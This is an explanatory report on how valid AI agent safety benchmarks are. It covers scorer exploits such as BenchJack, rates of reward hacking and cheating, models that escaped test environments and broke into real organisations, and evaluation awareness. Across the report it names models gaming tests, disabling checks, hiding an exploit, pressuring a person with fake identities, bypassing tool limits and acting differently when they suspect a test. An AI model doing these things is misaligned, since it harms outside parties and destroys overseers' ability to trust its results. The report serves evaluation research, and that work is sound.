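A scorer can be accurate only if someone has decided what counts as a violation. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks that test whether AI agents behave safely and securely.

| What the benchmark tells the agent | Benchmarks | Share |
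|---|---|---|
| No safety or security requirement | 49 | 61% |
| General goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" | 19 | 24% |
| Rules that someone could check | 7 | 9% |
| Unclear from the published information | 5 | 6% |

In CAR-bench, a test of voice assistants in cars, the assistant must list the details of an action and get the user's explicit confirmation before it uses certain tools. This is one rule that a program or a person can check by reading the transcript.

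A benchmark may leave a rule unstated on purpose. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents agree to harmful requests, expects a model to refuse to forge a passport without being told to refuse. A company that sells a general assistant would want to know whether it does, and a reminder in the prompt would spoil the test. AgentHarm also has a scoring guide for each task, so its scorer has a standard to apply. The 61% therefore measures how many benchmarks leave agents to infer the rules, which is less serious than having no rules at all.

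The problem is worse when nobody could write a rule that fits the expected answers, because an engineer then has no consistent requirement to check the scorer against. Hong and colleagues tried to work out the rules behind CRMArenaPro, which tests agents that handle customer records. One task requires the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer should count as "qualified" after recent discussions. Another requires it to answer almost the same question. Benchmarks also conflict with each other. MobileSafetyBench requires an agent to ask permission every time it shares private information, while MPCI requires it to judge whether the social setting makes sharing appropriate.

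### Whether safety benchmarks agree

Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks of agent safety and found that 24 measure only unsafe behaviour. On these, an agent that refuses every request, or is too weak to do anything, looks perfectly safe. The paper on WASP, a web-browsing benchmark, calls this "security by incompetence". A model can also be more dangerous than its predecessor even if it attempts harm less often. Suppose an older model attempts a harmful action in 50% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, so harm occurs in 5% of runs. A newer model attempts it in only 20% of runs but succeeds in 90% of those attempts, so harm occurs in 18% of runs.

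The researchers then ran 12 models on AgentHarm and on two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For ODCV-Bench, they used the scores its creators had released. The table shows all figures as published, and higher numbers mean less safe behaviour.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo (injection) | InjecAgent (injection) | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
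| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's W. Without ties, it is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of benchmarks and n the number of models. To get S, one adds up each model's ranks, takes the difference between each total and the average total, and sums the squares of those differences. W is 1 when every benchmark ranks the models identically, and it averages 0.25 when four rankings are unrelated. For the 11 models with complete results, Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94. They concluded that there was no evidence of agreement.

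However, the AgentDojo column may be inverted. The researchers calculated it as one minus the benchmark's "security" score. If that score already counts successful attacks, the subtraction makes the safest models look the least safe. It is odd that, in the published results, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell for every attack in AgentDojo and none of the 50 in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues attribute this to very capable models following all instructions, including an attacker's, and point out that the models rank similarly in most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But those rankings would match just as well if all of them were reversed, so the match doesn't rule out an inverted column.

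With tied models sharing a rank, the rounded scores give a W of about 0.19 if this column is right and about 0.56 if it is reversed. The published 0.10 may reflect a different treatment of ties. If the column is reversed, the benchmarks agree moderately, mainly because Grok 4.20 comes last on all four. InjecAgent contributes little either way, because ten of the 11 models scored zero, and a model that scores zero in 50 attempts could still have a true rate of up to 7%.

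Some of the disagreement doesn't depend on that column. Gemini 3.1 Pro is among the safest models on AgentHarm but has the second-worst result on ODCV-Bench. The benchmarks measure different behaviors, and a model can refuse to help a criminal but still falsify a report to meet a sales target. A developer that wants to claim its model is safe in both respects needs a valid test of each.

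## When an agent can reach the answers or the scorer

A scorer can be wrong on its own, but an agent that runs commands can also tamper with it. Suppose the airline's refund agent could open and change every file on the computer that holds the bookings, the expected outcome and the scorer. It could read the expected outcome before replying to the customer, or pay the forbidden refund and then edit the scorer to report a success. A perfect score would then no longer show that the agent had followed the airline's rules.

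### Shared machines and published answers

Programming benchmarks are prone to this problem because the scorer has to run the agent's code. In SWE-bench, the hidden tests run in the same container (a sealed-off part of a computer) as the code the agent has changed. The scorer first restores the original test files, which undoes any edits the agent made to them, but it leaves other files the agent has added. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that one added file of nine lines can change every reported result to a pass. The tests are still correct, but the scorer reads their results from a place the agent can alter.

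An agent that can find the answers can raise its score without tampering with the scorer. Many benchmarks use real problems that someone has already solved, so the solutions are often online or in the project's record of code changes. Wang and colleagues note that the programming model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench but had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from that record. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%.

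The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as NIST's testing centre was then called, also reports in its *Background* that Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught models looking up benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. CAISI had a similar problem with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string called a flag. Agents found one flag in a configuration file that CAISI had accidentally left within their reach.

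These leaks differ from answers a model memorized in training, because an agent can look up an answer during a test even if the benchmark appeared after the model's training ended.

### The Berkeley study

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*, in which they tried to get high scores without doing the tasks. Their agent did not solve a single task. It still scored 100%, or very close to it, on six of eight benchmarks, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026). It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld.

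The team also built BenchJack, a tool that directs an AI coding agent to search a benchmark for such weaknesses. The coding agent reads the benchmark's software, works out where the scorer handles material that a tested agent can influence, and writes an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's normal procedure and use only information and actions available to a tested model. Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine, including OSWorld. The score on the tenth, AgentBench, was below 90%.

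BenchJack reported 219 flaws, which the researchers sorted into eight classes. The table shows how many of the ten benchmarks had each class as a main flaw. Four of the benchmarks had two main flaws.

| Weakness | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The agent and the scorer share an environment | 4 |
| The scorer relies on output that the agent can alter | 4 |
| The agent can reach the answers | 2 |
| The scorer runs code or commands that the agent supplies | 2 |
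| The scorer looks only for certain text | 1 |
| The scoring rules have gaps | 1 |
| An AI judge can obey instructions hidden in an answer | 0 |
| The agent has more access than it needs | 0 |

Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. A benchmark with 50 flaws that each affect one task can therefore be more reliable than a benchmark with one flaw in how it isolates the scorer from the agent.

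The researchers then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. When the agent and the scorer run together, a repair can block one exploit without separating the agent from the scorer.

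Further rounds of attack and repair improved the four better-designed benchmarks. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of their tasks were exploitable, and BenchJack found no working exploit for WebArena or OSWorld. A different attacker might still find one, especially since Claude Code did both the attacking and the repairing.

### How often models cheat

The Berkeley researchers told their agents to look for exploits, so their results show what is possible. Transcripts of ordinary tests show that models try such exploits there too, so ordinary scores may also be inaccurate.

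METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, described early cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Models exploited bugs in its scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked, so they apparently knew that users did not want them. According to Wang and colleagues, METR found reward hacking in more than 30% of runs with o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Buntz reports that the rate reached 100% on some tasks where the model could see the scoring program.

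Later that year, CAISI used AI reviewers to search the transcripts of its own past tests for known kinds of cheating on each benchmark. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the reviewers became more reliable when they also had the intended solution, because they could then recognise when an agent had passed another way. People checked every successful case.

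Hamin and Edelman of CAISI report that models passed by cheating in 0.3% of Cybench runs, about 0.3% of SWE-bench Verified runs and 4.8% of runs on a private version of CVE-Bench. CVE-Bench asks an agent to use a particular software vulnerability, for example to make a server stop responding. Some models instead overwhelmed the server with data. These rates are lower bounds and average over models that behaved differently. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks by disabling checks or writing code to suit the tests, while CAISI found no such case for the other models. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in the Cybench comparison tried to guess at least one flag, and no guess succeeded.

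*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found much more cheating. The study tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed in 41.5% of runs, but in only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold.

That means 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, which Kouremetis contrasts with CAISI's 0.3%. But CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, and the comparable figure here is 15.4% (41.5% − 26.1%), about 50 times as high. The studies used different models and different ways of finding cheats, so the gap does not show how fast cheating has grown.

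Telling models not to cheat helped only partly. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more. Models also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure. In an earlier METR experiment, which MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces, the cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked models to use only methods the designer intended.

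Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five models it checked tried to cheat on its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking the models about their cheating was unreliable. They called it wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their reasoning, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and knows of no undetected cheating in those results.

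The definitions behind these rates differ. CAISI counts any solution that defeats the purpose of the measurement, whether or not a rule forbade it, while AISI counts actions that break a rule or go outside the task's scope.

### Lower rates in the newest models

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 6, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheat far less. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

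GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Being new is not enough to explain the low rates, since Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, also from November, cheated in 18.6% of runs. AISI found no clear trend with capability either, and thinks training methods matter more.

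Gray Swan's definition also covers more than tampering with a scorer or finding answers. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using.

A model's cheating rate may also be low partly because the model recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user peralice put Fable 5.2 in an environment with a deliberate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice calls the results tentative. But if Fable 5.2 recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, its 4.1% rate may understate how often it cheats in real work.

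### What cheating does to a safety conclusion

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

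| Runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Leaving out the six cheating runs gives 50%, but from only four tasks. The runs don't show whether the model could have solved the other six tasks honestly.

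METR considered none of its three estimates robust. It still judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI, so its independent evaluation depended partly on the developer's own results.

Counting a cheated run as a success can cause a false alarm about a dangerous capability, while counting it as a failure, as METR normally does, can cause false reassurance. The best remedy is to close the shortcut and run the task again. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by ddkang, reports that agents' success rates fell after the benchmark's developers closed two sets of loopholes. Testers who can't repeat the runs can at least report the score both with and without the cheated passes.

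Tests of hacking are harder to interpret because breaking into the test environment takes the same skill the test is meant to measure. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that the environment must be more secure than the agent's intended target. AISI once accidentally set a hacking task that was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The only honest score on that task was zero, but the attempt was evidence of both the model's skill and its willingness to leave the permitted area.

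Cheating on a test of good conduct gives false reassurance. An agent that pays the forbidden refund and then deletes the entry would pass a scorer that reads only the database. The transcript would reveal the payment, unless the agent could edit that too. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Mythos Preview, which describes the model using an exploit and then deleting it to avoid detection.

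### Keeping the agent and the scorer apart

Since instructions do not reliably stop cheating, the environment has to make it difficult. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend strong isolation and separate access rights for the agent and the answers. In the refund test, the agent would reach the bookings only through its tools, while the answers, scorer and transcript stayed on another machine. In a programming test, the harness could copy the finished code to a clean machine and run the tests there. The tests would still have to run the agent's code, so a separate program should compare its output with the right answers.

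Testers can also plant canaries, which are random values in places an honest agent has no reason to look. If an agent repeats one, it has gone somewhere it shouldn't, and its score is not reliable. This method does not detect an agent that reads the value but never repeats it.

CAISI now runs programming tests offline, but in hacking tests it lets agents install software and visit approved websites. Real attackers use the internet, so a fully offline test could underestimate how much a model could help them.

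Test runs should also be kept separate from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated even with an empty record. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Rejecting the cheat was not enough to stop it from spreading, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it. Unless a test is meant to measure teamwork, each run should therefore start with no trace of earlier ones.

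## When the environment differs from its description

A test environment may fail to separate an agent from the scorer, the answers or the outside world even when its description says that it does. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of the environments it used to test models' hacking skills had an open internet connection, although it had told the models in their instructions that they had none. Several models had used the connection to break into the systems of real organisations. Nobody had checked that the environments matched their description.

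### The open connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises like those in Cybench, set on simulated networks that the model had to break into. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several AI developers, had built the environments. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and reports that neither knew the connection was open. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular also calls the access unintentional and promises customers a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and assumptions. The promise suggests that the companies had no shared written specification. Without one, an engineer at Irregular could have inspected the environment and seen nothing wrong.

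Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that OpenAI's own models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic started the review and stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, and had found three incidents by July 24. The earliest incident now known dates from January, so the fault went unnoticed for about six months. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

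In the first incident, the exercise's fictional company had the same name as a real website. Four runs attacked the real site and got into a database with several hundred rows of user data. In the second, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In the third, a model broke into an unrelated company's systems.

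Irregular normally checks that an invented name does not belong to a real company or website, but it missed this one because the site was little known. Someone could also register a name after it passes the check, so Irregular wants to review its environments before each run. That may be hard to fit in, because it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations.

### The search for affected runs

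Anthropic needed three attempts to establish how many of its tests had led to a break-in.

| Search | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 runs of hacking tests | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August | A set of transcripts that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, from January |
| Reported in September | About 481 million transcripts, of which Claude examined 9.2 million more closely | The same four incidents and no others as serious |

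As Anthropic (2026) explains, the July search covered runs in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet. To save time, Anthropic used an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed some transcripts from environments that were also connected. Staff came across them while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. A search limited to environments believed to be connected can miss those wrongly believed to be isolated.

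Anthropic's third search included training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic first scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, then had Claude read the 2% that had them. The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. If it caught only half of such incidents, it would have had a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. The evidence is weaker, however, because the search's designers already knew what those four looked like.

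Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts after the fact. A reviewer who read a random tenth of the transcripts would have had a 47% chance of seeing at least one of the six. The connection itself was much easier to find, because it was open whether or not a model used it. A tester could have found it before the first run by requesting a public web page from inside the environment.

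That request would have had to come from every machine an agent might control. In the first incident, the model's own machine had direct internet access. In the third, the model got online through the machines it was supposed to attack, so a request sent only from its starting point could have failed even though the environment wasn't sealed.

Transcripts can also fail to reveal a fault. An open connection that no model uses doesn't appear in them, and the model's reasoning can mislead the reader. Anthropic tested one of its standard monitors on the run with the malicious package, in which the model kept describing the internet as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the reasoning was included, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results.

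### Why the error led to harm

Anthropic had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the environment. The prompt added no real protection, because its statement about the internet was true only if the configuration was correct. The areas of greatest risk also had the weakest monitoring. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its internal security, but concedes that it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outside companies.

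Some exercises had also become impossible to complete. In the third incident, the environment switched the target machine off after 24 hours, although runs in these incidents lasted up to 34 hours. The model then looked for its target elsewhere. In the January incident, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times before it reached its text limit.

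A working way to end the task might have prevented some of the harm. When Anthropic replayed the third incident and told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

The prompts also stated a fact where they should have given an instruction. If the environment is misconfigured, "You have no internet access" is false and gives the model a reason to treat real websites as simulated, while "Do not access the internet" still applies. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. Irregular's instructions for the exercise with the shared name did include the target's internal addresses, but a model can treat an address as a starting point rather than a limit.

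Replays of the first incident suggest that a clear limit could have helped. Claude Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's website in about 69% of unmodified replays. The rate fell to 23% when the website displayed a notice prohibiting access, and to zero when the operator told the model that access was not permitted.

A limit in the opening prompt may lose its effect during a long run, though. In replays of the second incident, 90% of runs stopped immediately after a reminder of the permitted targets, but only 40% stopped if the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. The original run had nearly 1,900 actions.

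### Two readings of the same incidents

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompt had told the models they were in a simulation, the models had written that they were, and Anthropic largely accepted that they believed it. By September, it also blamed the models for interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue and for carrying on with a task even when this could cause harm.

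Anthropic changed its view after a fuller investigation, in which it read the models' reasoning more closely, replayed edited versions of the transcripts and examined the models' internal activity. It was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package. In one experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of these results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time.

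Anthropic then replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead just as often as before, in about 45% of replays. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. It still looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of the replays that included this statement.

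Some evidence of misconduct was available from the start, since the July report noted that Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real system and continued. Anthropic now says it was in a hurry to disclose and should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said.

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened in sealed environments. But the faulty set-up makes the misconduct harder to interpret, because the operator had told the models something false and, in some cases, given them a task they could not finish. The runs show that the models could behave this way, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often the models would do so with accurate instructions. Anthropic has since tried to study that question in simulation.

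### One fault at three developers

OpenAI and Meta had similar incidents in environments from the same contractor, Irregular. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that its models, also falsely told they had no internet access, had attacked a real website with the same name as Irregular's fictional target. A day later, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular". The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) includes Irregular's reply that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

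US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that the incident raised fundamental questions about its containment, its monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Those questions apply to all three developers, since each relied on an outside company's environment and none caught the fault in time.

If three developers report similar scores from one contractor's environments, the agreement is not independent confirmation, because a single fault could have distorted all three scores.

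Irregular traces the publicly reported problem to the one scenario with the shared name. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different exercises, which suggests that the open connection was not limited to that scenario. Switching it off would remove the name clash but leave any other open environments connected.

### What the open connection did to the scores

The scorer in a capture-the-flag exercise checks whether the model found the flag. In the four transcripts that Anthropic describes in detail, no model appears to have found it, so a scorer would have recorded failures for models that had broken into real organisations. At least one of these failures was false, because no agent could have retrieved the flag after the environment switched off the target. The scores alone would have given a developer false reassurance about what the model could do. The size of this error is uncertain,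 since the models mostly used basic methods against poorly protected systems.

In other runs, the connection could have raised the score. Without harming anyone, a model might have downloaded a useful tool or looked up a published solution, and received credit for a skill it would not have shown in a sealed environment.

Anthropic's published totals count serious break-ins, which is the right priority for limiting harm but does not show which scores are still valid. To determine that, the company would need to identify every run with a working connection, including those in which nothing bad happened, and repeat them in a sealed environment.

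### Britain's tests with internet access

AISI had a similar incident in July, although it had deliberately connected its environment to the internet so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, a model created fake online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic three days after the activity began, and staff contained it within an hour.

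AISI had assumed, without verifying it, that the models would use the internet only for tools, and it did not revisit that assumption quickly enough as models improved. Its prompts named some systems as off limits, according to OpenAI, but did not specify how the models could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to treat the exercise as unsolvable within the rules. That can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because it also occurred in runs with correct instructions.

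These faults make the models harder to compare. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), but comparing these rates is fair only if the faulty prompts were spread evenly between the two models. The runs also influenced each other through the public internet. In its one bad run, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's model had left online, so it might have behaved differently if AISI had tested it alone.

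### A head start in the Zero Energy test

A later AISI test had a different kind of set-up error. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the set-up error gave the model a head start.

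The head start makes the test easier than specified, so it could cause a false alarm. Repeating the run does not correct for this. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%, but only on a network with the same error. The rate from the intended starting point could be lower, and how much lower depends on how hard the skipped steps were.

A comparison between models can still be valid despite such an error. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which served as a control, failed every time. If it had the same head start, the extra access was not enough to make the test easy, and the newer models are much better at this kind of attack. The claim that they could break into a similar network from outside is less well supported until AISI repeats the test with the error corrected. The simulation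 also had no security staff trying to stop the attack, but this was by design. It is a matter of validation because it limits how far the result applies to real companies.

AISI disclosed the error with the result, so readers can allow for it. For months, developers had used the scores from the tests with the open connection without knowing that anything was wrong.

### Tests on real websites

Some tests use the live internet as their environment, so other people's websites become part of the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real sites. In separate cases, it submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, or got around a restriction to reach data that required payment or an access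 token. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considers the effects minimal and these cases much less severe than the break-ins.

Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Like the sealed networks, the tool was less restrictive than its designers thought. A tester who relied on those limits would have been wrong about which pages the model could reach, and so about what information it could use in its answers.

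When a model submits a form on a real agency's website during a test, that is direct evidence of what it will do outside a simulation. But testers can't inspect the site's code or reset it between runs, and a wrong action affects real people. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects real sites, but tests of web browsing will then need simulated ones. Someone will have to check that models treat these as they would treat the originals, because a model that fills in a form on a simulated site may have worked out that nobody will receive it.

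## When the model recognises that it is being tested

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable analysers to diesel cars and drove them on public roads in California. Two of the cars were Volkswagens that had met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit in the same road tests, which suggests the method was sound. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the Volkswagens used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and other readings to detect an official test, and ran the full pollution controls only during the test.

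The laboratory had measured the emissions correctly, but the cars behaved differently there than on the road. Recalibrating the instruments and repeating the test would not have revealed the fault. Only a comparison with emissions on the road could do that, and the European Union has required road tests for new types of car since 2017.

A safety test predicts how an AI model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way during the test, so validating a test includes checking that it is realistic. Unlike the air flowing over a wing, a model may act differently if it notices the test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. A capable model can infer this from the situation without being programmed to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program its cars to detect emissions tests.

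### Why a model may behave better or worse in a test

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report from AISI, distinguishes two things a model might notice. It may conclude that the servers and people it deals with are simulated, or it may realise that the test is about its conduct. These tend to cause opposite errors. An airline agent that thinks the bookings are invented might pay a forbidden refund because no real money is at stake, which would be a false alarm. An agent that suspects the airline is checking its obedience might refuse a refund it would otherwise have paid, which would be false reassurance.

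In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas the Volkswagens did better. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. But telling it what the test measured changed the success rate substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning it was meant to obey.

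This finding may help explain why Fable 5.2 cheated much less in peralice's experiment when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. The added line described a benchmark of "agent behaviour", so it also hinted at the test's purpose. However, peralice found that the same model did cheat on a programming task whose flaw was accidental.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure test recognition is to count how often a model mentions, in its reasoning or answers, that it may be in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gave rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the rate for Chinese models rose from near zero to almost the American level within a few months.

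The most striking recent figure comes from AISI's testing of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct. AISI announced its findings on December 2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports the figure. To consider a possibility is not to believe it, and a cautious model might raise the same suspicion in real work. But a rate this high could hide a great deal of misconduct. If a is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, r its rate of harm in those runs and u its rate in the others, the test will show

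observed rate = a·r + (1 − a)·u

Suppose a model recognises the test in 96% of runs and always behaves well in those, but does harm in 20% of the others. Testers would see harm in 0.8% of all runs. If the model never suspected a test in real use, the true rate would be 20%, which is 25 times as high, a gap similar to the Jetta's. Discarding the runs in which the model recognised the test would not fully solve the problem, because only 40 runs out of 1,000 would remain, and those might differ from the rest in other ways, such as being shorter.

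Results are also hard to interpret when a model rarely mentions being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from an earlier GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The newer model may have suspected a test less often, or it may have written down less of its suspicion.

Testers can also question a model directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues showed a model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test. They also asked a model about its own situation after a run. These questions measure whether a model can recognise a test, but not whether it was thinking about one during the run. In AISI's later work, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified alignment testing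 as the purpose 45% of the time.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 about the real-world harm it might be causing in a replay of its incident, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers. The share rose to 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read.

A third method looks for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity. For the Mythos 5.2 system card (the report published with the model), an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 after an investigation of these signals. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos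 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with AISI's 96%, which came from a different test and counted any run in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested.

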